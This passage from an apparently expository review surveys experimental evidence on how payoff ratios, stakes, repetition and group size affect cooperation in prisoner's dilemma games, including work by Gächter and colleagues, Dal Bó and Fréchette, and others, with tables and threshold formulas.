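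These results give no sign that cooperation collapses when the payoffs become real, but they do not show what happens when real payoffs become ten times larger. Comparing paid with unpaid games is not the same as comparing high with low stakes, because an unpaid participant may imagine a prize of thousands of dollars while a paid participant may earn only a few. Payment might therefore not predict cooperation in these data even if people became much less cooperative once the sums were large.

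Show-up fees lower the temptation, risk and efficiency indices but not K. In seven studies that varied the fee, participants who received one cooperated about 0.20 standard deviations more. Across the full set of studies, Jin and colleagues found no association between show-up fees and cooperation. These results are too little evidence to choose between K and the other three indices.

The claim that ratios matter more than amounts therefore rests on comparing separate literatures, one on how payoffs relate to each other and one on what happens when experimenters multiply them. The two may differ in participants, procedures and the range of games. A pooled analysis could estimate both effects at once:

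log-odds of cooperation = a + b × K + c × log(stake)

The researchers would first have to convert payments from different countries and decades into comparable units, such as hours of local wages. They would also have to specify which changes in K and stakes they were comparing. Comparing b with c directly would mean little, because K has no natural equivalent of a tenfold increase in money. If b were 0.887, for example, raising K by 0.2 would change the log-odds by 0.18. A tenfold rise in stakes would have a larger effect if it changed the log-odds by more than 0.18 in either direction.

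### Why differences between studies do not show cause

A strong association between payoffs and cooperation across studies does not necessarily mean that the payoffs caused the difference. Researchers choose payoffs for their own reasons, as Gächter and colleagues point out, and their instructions and task descriptions also differ. Suppose one researcher expects a group to cooperate very little and gives it a mild game to leave room for variation, while another expects a cooperative group and gives it a harsh game. The mild game could then appear to produce less cooperation, even if every participant would have cooperated more in the mild game than in the harsh one.

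In the American data, later studies tended to use games with a lower K but found slightly more cooperation, so an analysis that ignored the year would understate the association between K and cooperation. *The changes in cooperation among strangers in China* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also found a rise in cooperation, across 254 studies from 1999 to 2019. Researchers can adjust for the year of a study, but not for unrecorded differences in wording or recruitment.

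Participants' trust in each other may also differ between studies. In *Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation*, Balliet and Van Lange (2012) asked whether trust is more closely linked to cooperation when people's interests conflict more. In the published version (2013), they interpret their results as support for the view that trust matters only where interests conflict. They also found that the link between trust and cooperation varies by country. If harsh games were more common in countries where people trust strangers less, part of the effect that a regression attributes to payoffs could come from trust. Because the effect of a harsh game may also depend on trust, one pooled coefficient may not apply to every population.

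Comparisons within a study avoid many of these problems because the same researchers use the same procedures for each version of the game. The best pooled evidence that payoff structure affects cooperation comes from Jin and colleagues, who combined 74 such comparisons from 43 studies. Cooperation was 0.49 standard deviations lower when the conflict of interest was high than when it was low, with a confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.63. When players can only cooperate or defect, that is roughly equivalent to cooperation falling from 50% to 30%.

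The true average may be smaller, because less precise studies reported larger effects, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The effect also varied widely. Jin and colleagues' 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from a fall of 1.37 standard deviations to a rise of 0.39. The comparison is only between high and low conflict, so it cannot show whether participants were responding to the temptation to defect, the loss from being exploited or the value of mutual cooperation.

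## Experiments that change one payoff ratio at a time

Changing R affects both temptation and efficiency, and changing P affects both efficiency and risk. An experimenter who changes only one of these payoffs and leaves the other three alone therefore can't easily tell which incentive people are responding to.

### Changing R or P

Charness and colleagues changed only R, which was $3, $4, $5 or $6 depending on the session. T was always $7, P was $2 and S was $1. Each of the 348 participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, played once. After choosing, they guessed what percentage of people had cooperated, and earned $3 if they were within five percentage points. Another 199 people read the instructions and guessed the cooperation rate without playing.

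| R | Temptation | Efficiency | Cooperation rate | Players' average guess | Non-players' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 23% | 32% | 46% |
| $4 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 34% | 43% | 53% |
| $5 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 51% | 48% | 56% |
| $6 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 60% | 58% | 63% |

Cooperation rose with every extra dollar. Each participant played only one game, so the rise cannot come from participants comparing games. But temptation fell as efficiency rose, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

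The four games also differ in whether mutual cooperation gives the players the largest total. When R is $3, they earn more in total if one exploits the other ($8) than if both cooperate ($6), and when R is $4 the totals are equal. Only the games with an R of $5 or $6 satisfy 2R > T + S. The ten-point difference between those two games is significant only at the 10% level, and only in a one-tailed test. The largest step, 17 points, comes between $4 and $5, where mutual cooperation starts to give the largest total.

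Engel and Zhurakhovska (2016), in *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?*, changed P instead. Each of 96 students in Bonn made choices in 11 games with the same T, R and S, and learned no results until the end. At the lowest P, a player facing a defector earned the same by cooperating as by defecting. At the highest, mutual cooperation paid no more than mutual defection, so the games at the two ends were not strict prisoner's dilemmas. Defection rose steadily with P, but a higher P both raises risk and lowers efficiency, so either could explain the rise. Charness and colleagues add that people who make 11 choices, knowing that only one will count, may not behave like people who make a single choice that is certain to count.

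Engel and Zhurakhovska also tried to separate the motives by measuring the students' traits. If fear of exploitation drives defection, people who dislike losses or risks should defect more readily. These two traits predicted choices only when the analysis also included the students' expectations, their generosity in a separate task and the interaction between the two traits. This is weak evidence that fear drives defection, because the analysis fits many variables to the choices of about 84 students.

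### Changing T and S

Changing T and S instead avoids this overlap. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, used four games with high and low values of T and S but the same R and P, so efficiency was constant. Both greed and fear helped predict who cooperated, and according to Gächter and colleagues, greed had the larger effect.

Greed and fear are not fully independent even in this design, because both have T − S as their denominator. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, raising T to 6 increases greed from 0.40 to 0.50 but also lowers fear from 0.20 to 0.17. The same increase in T changes temptation but not risk.

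In a companion experiment, Schmidt and colleagues changed R and P across six games and kept T and S constant. Greed and fear had similar effects, but this result is hard to interpret. When T − S is fixed, lowering R by one point raises greed by as much as raising P by one point raises fear, and both changes reduce R − P by one point. The similar effects could therefore mean that players were equally concerned about temptation and exploitation, or that they cared only about R − P.

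Participants in both experiments learned the result of each game before playing the next, and these results affected their later choices. Ahn and colleagues also found that people were more likely to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if they had succeeded in earlier coordination games, in which players do best by matching each other's choices. This effect was stronger among people who had played the earlier games with the same partner throughout.

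Vlaev and Chater, whose participants also received feedback, found that people cooperated more in games with a higher K and that preceding games influenced their choices. An experiment with many games may therefore measure how people respond to differences between games as well as to the payoffs in each one.

Two other groups, Au and colleagues and Ng and Au, withheld results until the end of series of 16 to 28 games. They studied how much riskier cooperating is than defecting, which they measured as:

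riskiness = (R − S) / ((R − S) + (T − P))

Riskiness here is (R − S)/(T − P), the gap between a cooperator's best and worst payoffs divided by the same gap for a defector. Risk-averse participants cooperated more in games with low riskiness, and risk-seeking participants cooperated more in games with high riskiness. But as Gächter and colleagues point out, lowering T or raising R also increases this measure, so the risk-seekers could have been responding to weaker temptation or greater efficiency.

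### Eight games that separate the three indices

Gächter and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,993 participants in total. In the preliminary one, 62 students at the University of Nottingham each played 15 games without feedback. The games covered almost the whole possible range of each index, and cooperation varied from 37% to 77%. Raising efficiency by 0.1 increased cooperation by 4.0 percentage points, while temptation and risk had no significant effect. However, only a few pairs of games differed in a single index.

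The two main experiments use eight games in which the three indices vary independently. R is always 500 points. Setting T at 600 or 800 makes temptation 0.17 or 0.38, and setting P at 200 or 400 makes efficiency 0.60 or 0.20. Changing P alone would also change risk, so S changes with P to keep risk at either 0.55 or 0.90. When P doubles from 200 to 400, for example, S doubles from 90 to 180. All eight games satisfy T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S.

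The last three columns show cooperation rates. Students and one group of online workers, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, played all eight games. The other online workers each played one.

| T | P | S | Temptation | Risk | Efficiency | Students, eight games | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
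| 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

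The options had the neutral labels A and B. Before choosing, participants had to answer eight questions about the payoffs correctly, which makes it unlikely that they misread the game. They also estimated the probability that the other player would choose A, but earned nothing for accuracy. Those who played all eight games were paid for one game, picked at random. Students earned £4.79 on average and workers $5.00, for about half an hour. Workers who played one game earned $3.13 for about 15 minutes.

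In the within-subject experiment, raising temptation by 0.1 reduced cooperation by 4.1 percentage points among students and 5.1 among workers. Raising efficiency by 0.1 increased cooperation by 2.5 points among students and 1.5 among workers. Risk had no significant effect in either group. The pattern was the same in both groups even though workers cooperated more overall, so it is not limited to one level of cooperativeness. But 24% of the workers dropped out during the experiment, and those who stayed may have been unusually attentive.

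Gächter and colleagues describe temptation as the most influential index in this experiment, but that ranking depends partly on the units. If payoffs are not negative and 2R > T + S, temptation cannot reach 0.5, while efficiency can come close to 1. A change of 0.1 is therefore a much larger share of temptation's range than of efficiency's. Among students, raising temptation from the experiment's low value to its high value lowered cooperation by about 9 points on average, and doing the same with efficiency raised it by about 10. Among workers, temptation clearly had the larger effect, lowering cooperation by about 11 points, while efficiency raised it by about 5.

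About two thirds of participants in each group cooperated in some games and defected in others. Nearly a third were inconsistent at least once, cooperating in a high-temptation game but defecting in the otherwise equivalent low-temptation game. Such inconsistencies were more common for risk, at 37% of students and 43% of workers, as one would expect if people paid little attention to risk.

### When each person plays only one game

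Gächter and colleagues preregistered the between-subject experiment, which used the same eight games and online platform and nearly the same instructions. Temptation no longer had a significant effect. Its coefficient was −0.032, a fall in cooperation of 0.3 percentage points for each 0.1 rise in temptation. Efficiency still had a significant effect, with a coefficient of 0.179, or a rise in cooperation of 1.8 points for each 0.1 rise in efficiency. Risk again had no significant effect.

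For temptation, the 95% confidence interval in the between-subject experiment runs from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 1.9 for each 0.1. This excludes the fall of 5.1 among workers who played all eight games, so imprecision does not explain why the two estimates differ. For risk, the between-subject interval, from about −0.14 to 0.12, excludes Mengel's estimate of −0.255, as do the intervals for both groups in the within-subject experiment.

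Gächter and colleagues offer three possible reasons why temptation mattered only when people saw several games. Temptation appeals to self-interest, and people may consider it mainly when changes in T make it salient. Participants may also feel they ought to respond to the changes, which would be a demand effect. Finally, people may learn from playing several games. Cooperation in the within-subject experiment generally declined from round to round, even though participants received no feedback.

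These explanations are speculative, as Gächter and colleagues acknowledge, and the experiments cannot distinguish between them. If the cause is salience, meaning that seeing several values of T makes people notice a real incentive, the within-subject result should apply to anyone who compares alternatives before acting. If it is a demand effect, with participants trying to please the experimenter, we learn little from the result about behaviour outside the laboratory. Both explanations also need to account for why risk had no significant effect, even though it varied just as visibly across the games. Gächter and colleagues suggest that risk matters only to people who expect the other player to defect, and most of them want to defect anyway.

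The between-subject experiment changed the practical advice. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gaechter, Lee and Sefton, 2020) concluded that reducing temptation was the most important way to improve cooperation. *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2021) still emphasised temptation, based on two within-subject studies. The 2024 paper, which added the between-subject experiment, instead recommends increasing the benefits of mutual cooperation relative to mutual defection.

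In the between-subject experiment, the effects of temptation and efficiency depended on each other, which complicates this advice. When efficiency was high, cooperation averaged 62.5% at low temptation and 56% at high temptation. When efficiency was low, it averaged 48.5% at low temptation and 54.5% at high temptation. These two differences nearly cancel out, so the average effect of temptation is close to zero. At low temptation, cooperation was 14 points higher in each high-efficiency game than in its low-efficiency counterpart. At high temptation, it was 3 points higher in one pair of games and the same in the other.

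There is no obvious reason why cooperation rose with temptation in the low-efficiency games, and the result may be due to chance. Temptation may still have a larger effect when efficiency is high, as it did among workers who played all eight games. When mutual cooperation adds little to what both players would get by defecting, there may be less cooperation for temptation to undermine. But Gächter and colleagues found no such difference among students, and they did not design the experiments mainly to test how the indices interact.

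### How much of the effect runs through beliefs

Payoffs can affect cooperation directly or by changing what people expect from each other. Someone willing to cooperate only if the other player does may defect in a high-temptation game because they think the other player is likely to be tempted, even if the higher payoff does not appeal to them.

Gächter and colleagues estimated the two routes by measuring how each index changed beliefs and then how beliefs were related to choices. Among students, raising temptation by 0.1 reduced the expected probability of cooperation by about 1.5 percentage points (coefficient −0.147). The coefficient relating beliefs to cooperation was 0.582. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of −0.086, or 21% of temptation's total effect of −0.408. The table shows the share of each effect that ran through beliefs.

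| Group | Temptation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Students, eight games | 21% | 37% |
| Workers, eight games | 15% | 23% |
| Workers, one game | No significant total effect | 15% |

The same calculation with Charness and colleagues' estimates gives beliefs a much larger share of the total effect, about 70%. In their regressions, an extra dollar for mutual cooperation raised players' guesses by 7.6 points, and each additional point was associated with a 0.9-point rise in the probability of cooperating. The indirect effect through beliefs was therefore about 7 points per dollar, compared with a direct effect of 3.

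Both sets of figures assume that beliefs cause choices and that nothing else influences the two. There is reason to doubt this, since cooperators' guesses in Charness and colleagues' data were 19 to 34 points higher than defectors' in the same game. Some people may have cooperated because they were optimistic, but others may have assumed that most people were like them, or adjusted their guess to justify their choice. If choices influence stated beliefs, the calculation exaggerates the indirect route. Charness and colleagues asked for guesses after the choice, which may have made this problem worse. Gächter and colleagues put the two questions on the same screen in random order.

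The non-players provide cleaner evidence for the first step because they had no choice of their own to justify. Their average guess about how often players cooperated rose from 46% when R was $3 to 63% when it was $6, so people expect others to respond to the payoffs. The non-players overestimated cooperation at every level of R, especially when R was low, so their expectations changed less than actual behaviour did.

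Beliefs in the between-subject experiment are harder to interpret because the options' labels predicted them far better than the payoffs did. Most participants apparently expected the other player to choose option A, whether A meant cooperating or defecting. The 15% share for efficiency may therefore be a poor guide to how people form expectations when the choices have meaningful names.

### Which ratio has the best causal support

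The strongest evidence is that people cooperate more when mutual cooperation is worth more relative to mutual defection. R was the same in all eight games, so raising efficiency meant lowering the payoff from mutual defection. Charness and colleagues instead raised the payoff from mutual cooperation. Cooperation increased in both cases, including in experiments where each person saw only one game. The K-index, which has the same numerator as efficiency, also predicted cooperation in every sample. Raising it by 0.1 increased cooperation by 3.8 points among students, 3.0 among workers who played eight games and 2.3 among those who played one.

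One weakness of the eight games is that holding risk constant as a percentage did not hold constant the number of points a player lost by being exploited. When P rose from 200 to 400 and S from 90 to 180, that loss doubled from 110 to 220 points. The larger loss could therefore partly explain why players cooperated less in the low-efficiency games. It is unlikely to be the main reason, because raising the loss from 220 to 360 points with efficiency unchanged had no significant effect on cooperation.

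The size of the efficiency effect is less certain than its direction. Raising R from $3 to $6 in Charness and colleagues' game increases efficiency by 0.33 and reduces temptation by 0.43. The predicted rise in cooperation is about 7 points with the coefficients from the between-subject experiment and about 26 points with the student coefficients from the within-subject experiment. The actual rise was 37 points. Two of Charness and colleagues' games fail the condition 2R > T + S, which may explain part of the gap, and students in a classroom may pay more attention to payoffs than online workers do. Temptation may also matter more in some one-shot settings than it did in the between-subject experiment.

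The evidence on temptation depends on the setting. Temptation reduced cooperation when participants compared several games, and Ahn and colleagues found that greed mattered when R − P stayed the same. But temptation had no average effect in the best between-subject test. Risk has the weakest support, since it had no significant effect in any of the three experiments by Gächter and colleagues.

These results don't identify the motive behind the efficiency effect. In a symmetric game, a larger R − P increases the appeal of mutual cooperation over mutual defection for players who want the largest total payoff, who want the worse-off player to do as well as possible, or who dislike inequality but still prefer more money. The results also don't show what happens when the same players meet again. Gächter and colleagues expect higher efficiency to encourage cooperation at the start of a repeated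 game and higher temptation to make cooperation harder to sustain.

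## Repeated play: temptation now against cooperation later

In a repeated game, a player who defects now may lose the other player's cooperation later. Whether that threat outweighs the temptation to defect depends on how long the game is likely to last. Experimenters often end the game at random, with a fixed probability, δ, of another round after each one. The expected number of later rounds is then δ / (1 − δ), or three if δ is 0.75.

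### How likely another round must be

Suppose the other player follows the strategy Nash described, now called "grim": cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. A player who defects gains T − R now but earns P instead of R in every later round. In units of R − P, that is a gain of g now and a loss of 1 in each later round. Cooperating is at least as good if:

g ≤ δ / (1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ g / (1 + g)

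In the running example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, g is 1.0, so this equilibrium threshold is 0.50. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.50, but it isn't necessarily likely, because mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

The loss from being exploited, l, does not appear in this condition, because the player is certain that the other will start by cooperating. Now suppose the player thinks the other is equally likely to follow the grim strategy or to defect in every round. Against a grim player, cooperating is better by δ / (1 − δ) − g. Against a constant defector, it is worse by l. Cooperating is at least as good on average if:

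δ / (1 − δ) − g ≥ l, which is the same as δ ≥ (g + l) / (1 + g + l)

Game theorists then call cooperation risk-dominant, meaning it is the safer choice for a player who has no idea which strategy to expect. The threshold is 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.60, in the running matrix. It always equals 1 − K, so cooperation becomes risk-dominant at a lower probability of another round when the conflict is milder.

Multiplying every payoff by ten changes neither g nor l, so the thresholds are still 0.50 and 0.60. Stake size doesn't affect the thresholds as long as players value money in proportion to its amount and the payoffs in every round are multiplied by the same number. Raising only R, from 3 to 4, lowers the thresholds to 0.25 and 0.40.

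The same comparison shows how confident a player must be that the other is following the grim strategy:

required belief = l / (l − g + δ / (1 − δ))

Researchers call this number the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. In the running matrix it is 100% when δ is 0.50, 50% when δ is 0.60, 20% when δ is 0.75 and 6% when δ is 0.90.

### Experiments with a random ending

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools the raw data from 15 papers, with 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. The data cover 32 combinations of δ, g and l. Participants played several repeated games, usually with a new partner each time. The table shows how many cooperated in the first round of a game.

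| Repeated game | Below equilibrium threshold | Above equilibrium threshold | Below risk-dominance threshold | Above risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 34% | 51% | 36% | 54% |
| 7th | 14% | 49% | 16% | 56% |
| 15th | 17% | 53% | 20% | 63% |

More than 80% of the participants below the equilibrium threshold were playing one-shot games, so the comparison is largely between playing once and playing repeatedly. Games between the two thresholds are more informative. Dal Bó and Fréchette found about as little cooperation in these as in one-shot games, although cooperation could have been an equilibrium.

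Even risk dominance did not guarantee that most people cooperated. Cooperation was risk-dominant in two sets of games with a δ of 0.875, but the loss from being exploited differed greatly between them. When g and l were both 0.33, the required belief was 5%, and 86% of participants cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. When g was 0.5 and l was 3.5, the required belief was 35%, and only about a third cooperated.

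An earlier experiment by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gives cleaner evidence because it varied the payoffs while keeping δ at 0.75. Cooperation could be an equilibrium in all three games. In a game below the risk-dominance threshold, with g at 2.57 and l at 1.86, they estimated that 66% of participants always defected. The estimate was 11% when g was 0.67 and l was 0.87, and zero when g was 0.09 and l was 0.57.

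Temptation can matter even when K stays the same. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* used two matrices with a K of 0.33. One has a g of 0.83 and an equilibrium threshold of 0.45, and the other a g of 1.17 and a threshold of 0.54. With δ at 0.50, mutual cooperation was more common in the game with the lower threshold.

In the pooled data for the seventh game, raising g by 1 lowers first-round cooperation by about 12 percentage points, and raising l by 1 lowers it by about 8. Both normalized ratios therefore appear to matter more in repeated games than risk and temptation did in the one-shot experiments by Gächter and colleagues.

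Dal Bó and Fréchette also checked whether payoff scale predicted cooperation after controlling for g, l and δ. It had no significant effect in the first, seventh or fifteenth game, which is consistent with scale invariance. But they report this in a footnote without coefficients, so it is unclear how large an effect the data could rule out.

Raising δ increases cooperation more as people gain experience. Using the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 in a game with g and l at 0.5 would increase first-round cooperation by about 13 percentage points in people's first repeated game, 39 in their seventh and 61 in their fifteenth. Participants were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate if their previous partner had started by cooperating. The thresholds may therefore predict behaviour less well in a relationship that people enter only once.

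### Experiments with a known last round

If everyone knows which round is the last, selfish players have no reason to cooperate in it. Cooperating in the round before then can't earn them cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Selfish players would therefore defect throughout the game, whatever the payoff ratios. In practice, people often cooperate until near the end.

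Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, adapted the required belief to a game of H rounds by replacing δ / (1 − δ) with H − 1, the number of later rounds:

required belief = l / (l − g + H − 1)

In the running matrix, it is 100% for two rounds and 20% for four. It is lower in a longer game because players can benefit from mutual cooperation for more rounds, while a player who stops cooperating after a defection can still be exploited only once.

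Across five earlier experiments with 340 participants, first-round cooperation was about 2.4 percentage points lower when the required belief was 10 points higher, after adjusting for g, l and the number of rounds. But most of those experiments used similar payoffs, so the required belief was closely correlated with the length of the game. Embrey and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with two game lengths and two payoff matrices, both with R = 51 and P = 39. Each participant played 20 or 30 repeated games with one matrix and one length.

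| T and S | Rounds | g | l | Required belief | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87 and 5 | 4 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| 87 and 5 | 8 | 3.00 | 2.83 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| 63 and 22 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| 63 and 22 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

The middle two rows test the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds. If that were the main reason, eight rounds should produce more cooperation than four even when the required belief is the same. The rates were equal in the first half of the experiment, and the 12-point gap in the second half is not statistically significant. With only three sessions for each version, though, a moderate effect of length remains possible.

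The experiment changed T and S together, so it cannot show whether temptation or the loss from exploitation mattered more. Mengel found that temptation best explains differences between finitely repeated games, which suggests that it mattered more here.

Cooperation in the last round fell to 3–4% in all four versions. Participants increasingly cooperated up to a planned round and then defected, and with practice they moved that round earlier. Excluding breakdowns in the first round, the most common point at which cooperation broke down in the most cooperative version came one round earlier for every ten games played.

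Embrey and colleagues used each participant's choices to simulate play over many more games than the participants had played. In the most cooperative version of the game, first-round cooperation could stay above 80%. When they gave the same simulated players the harsher payoffs, overall cooperation fell below 10% in fewer than 50 games.

### Larger groups

With more players, cooperation becomes riskier even if the payoffs stay the same. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, compared groups of two, three, four, six and nine. The gain from being the only defector and the loss from being the only cooperator did not depend on group size, so neither did the equilibrium threshold. But one defector is enough to end cooperation among players who follow the grim strategy. If each of the others is equally likely to follow that strategy or always defect, the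 risk-dominance threshold for N players is:

δ = (g + l) / (g + l + 0.5^(N − 2))

For the running matrix, it rises from 0.60 with two players to 0.75 with three, 0.86 with four and more than 0.99 with nine.

Participants could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and games lasted a minute on average. Average cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. The chance that a game would continue from one tenth of a second to the next was above the risk-dominance threshold for every group size, so again, passing the threshold did not ensure cooperation.

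The payoffs also affected cooperation. Raising g from 1 to 2 while l stayed at 1 lowered it by about 12 points, and raising l from 1 to 2 while g stayed at 1 lowered it by about 9. Each participant played all three versions, and comparing them may have contributed to these differences. The payoffs made less difference in larger groups, where cooperation was already lower.

### When stakes change between rounds

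So far, every round has been worth the same. More generally, cooperation can continue against a player following the grim strategy if:

g × current stake ≤ expected total of later stakes

The expected total loss from later rounds accounts for the chance that the game ends before each one. Multiplying the stakes of every round by ten increases the temptation to defect now and the expected later loss equally, so it doesn't change which is larger. Multiplying only the current round's stakes by ten makes the temptation ten times larger but leaves the expected later loss the same.

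Suppose each round is worth f times the one before. A round's expected value is then δf times that of the round before it. As long as δf is below 1, the later rounds are together worth δf / (1 − δf) times the current one, and the condition becomes:

δf ≥ g / (1 + g), which is the same as δ ≥ g / [f(1 + g)]

The risk-dominance threshold is also divided by f. The table applies both formulas to the running matrix.

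| Change in stakes each round | f | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall by 20% | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| No change | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Rise by 20% | 1.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Steady growth in the stakes therefore makes cooperation easier to sustain. If δf is 1 or more, the expected value of later rounds has no limit and outweighs any single temptation, though real stakes cannot grow forever.

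A single large round has the opposite effect. If δ is 0.75 and later rounds have ordinary stakes, players in the running matrix can sustain cooperation through a round worth up to three times the usual amount. This limit also depends on the payoff ratios. Raising R from 3 to 4 cuts g to one third and raises the limit to nine times the usual amount.

If players know that the largest round is the last, as they would in an AI race with a decisive final prize, no one can be punished later for defecting in it. Selfish players will therefore defect in that round whatever happened before, so threatening to do so cannot protect cooperation in earlier rounds.

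### Collusion in booms

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (1986), by Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, applies this argument to firms that collude on prices and argues that collusion is hardest to sustain when demand is high. Suppose two firms charge a high price and earn 3 each. A firm that slightly undercuts the other takes almost all of the combined profit of 6, but a price war then leaves both with nothing. The gain and the later loss per period are both 3, so g is 1.

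Rotemberg and Saloner assumed that firms can see current demand before setting prices and that a boom now does not make later booms more likely. A boom then raises the profit from undercutting but not the future profits at risk. In larger booms, the firms have to lower their agreed price until undercutting is no longer worthwhile. The model therefore predicts lower prices in booms, even if no firm breaks the agreement.

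The prediction changes if demand rises and falls predictably. *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior* (Haltiwanger and Harrington, 1991) shows that collusion is then hardest when demand is falling, because future profits are shrinking compared with the present gain. Falling demand corresponds to an f below 1.

The evidence is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to cement, whose price tended to move against the business cycle. Severin Borenstein and Andrea Shepard tested the role of expectations more directly in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets* (1996). They found that, for a given level of current demand, petrol stations' margins were higher when demand was about to rise. This fits the idea that future profits support collusion.

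Other studies favour different explanations. In *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (1994), Glenn Ellison re-examined an American railway cartel of the 1880s and found little evidence that booms caused its price wars. The evidence better supported Edward Green and Robert Porter's theory, in which firms cannot see each other's prices and so cannot tell cheating from weak demand.

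Judith Chevalier, Anil Kashyap and Peter Rossi studied supermarkets in *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?* (2003). A product's price fell when demand for it peaked, even if shoppers were not buying more overall. This suggests that shops advertised low prices on popular goods to attract customers. Low prices at times of high demand are therefore weak evidence that collusion has become harder.

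### Starting small

People who can divide a fixed total between rounds can keep the first one small and risk little while they learn about each other. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson studied this in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, using two-round games whose stakes always added up to 10. In a round with a stake of x, each player either took x or gave the other 3x. The four payoffs are therefore 4x, 3x, x and 0, so g and l are both 0.5 whatever the stake.

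Two selfish players who each know the other is selfish would defect in both rounds. But some people are willing to cooperate if they think the other player probably will too, and this gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate at first. By doing so, the selfish player gives up the first round's stake. If this persuades the partner to cooperate in the second round, the selfish player can defect then and gain three times that round's stake. With equal stakes of 5, cooperating first is worthwhile if the chance of persuading the partner is above 33%. The chance need only be above 22% with stakes of 4 and 6, and above 4% with stakes of 1 and 9.

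Moving more of the total to the second round therefore encourages cooperation in the first. But it also makes first-round cooperation a weaker sign of what the partner will do next and increases the temptation to defect at the end. Joint earnings should be highest when the second round is moderately larger than the first.

An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Samuelson supported this prediction. A computer chose splits at random for 110 participants, and earnings were highest with about a third of the total in the first round and two thirds in the second. Andreoni and colleagues then let 66 new participants propose the split, with the computer picking one of the two proposals in each pair. The best split was nearly the same as in the earlier experiment.

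Many participants, though far from all, learned to start small. In sessions of 20 games, the share who on average put more into the second round than the first rose from 36% in the first six games to 54% in the last six. In a session of 40 games, it rose from 45% to 64%. These groups had only 44 and 22 people, but the average amount put into the second round also rose significantly in both.

In the last ten games of the 20-game sessions, pairs earned about 10% more when players chose the split than when the computer did, partly because players increasingly avoided poor splits. But even when the second round held 40% to 60% of the total, pairs earned about 19% more if players had chosen the split. A balanced proposal may have signalled an intention to cooperate, or cooperative people may have been more likely to propose one. The experiment shows that the division of the stakes matters, but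 it kept the total at 10 and so did not test the effect of a larger total.

Players may cooperate less when they have the option of cooperating partially. In another version of their experiment, Martínez-Martínez and Normann let participants choose any level between full defection and full cooperation, so they could begin cautiously and cooperate more as others did the same. Cooperation was much lower than when participants could only cooperate or defect, and the differences between the payoff matrices no longer had a significant effect.

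## Experiments that multiply the stakes and keep the ratios

To test scale invariance directly, an experimenter multiplies all four payoffs by the same number, pays people accordingly and changes nothing else. Few experiments on the prisoner's dilemma do this. Several experiments that researchers cite as evidence about stakes also changed the payoff ratios, used pretend money or used a game in which players gain nothing by defecting.

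### Early studies of reward size

Psychologists' experiments in the 1960s and early 1970s gave conflicting results on whether people play differently for larger sums. McClintock and McNeel reported in 1966 that players cooperated more for a large money reward than for a small one. In the same year, Gallo found that pairs in a game about trucking firms cooperated more for money than for imaginary points. But Messé, Bolt and Sawyer (1971), in *Nonstructural determinants of behavior in the replicated prisoner's dilemma game*, found that the level of reward had no significant effect. Their participants cooperated more if they had signed up to play for money instead of research credit, and if they received clearer instructions.

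One possible reason for the conflict is that McClintock and McNeel did not use a true prisoner's dilemma. *The effects of reward structure and partner's cooperation upon strategy* (Solomon and Kaufmann, 1972) used the same type of game with a larger reward for mutual cooperation. If both players cooperated, each earned 10 points. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 and the cooperator nothing. If both defected, neither earned anything. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, defecting never earns more in this game. It only lets a player finish ahead of the other or avoid falling behind. When each point is worth more money, finishing ahead costs more, so selfish players have a stronger reason to cooperate.

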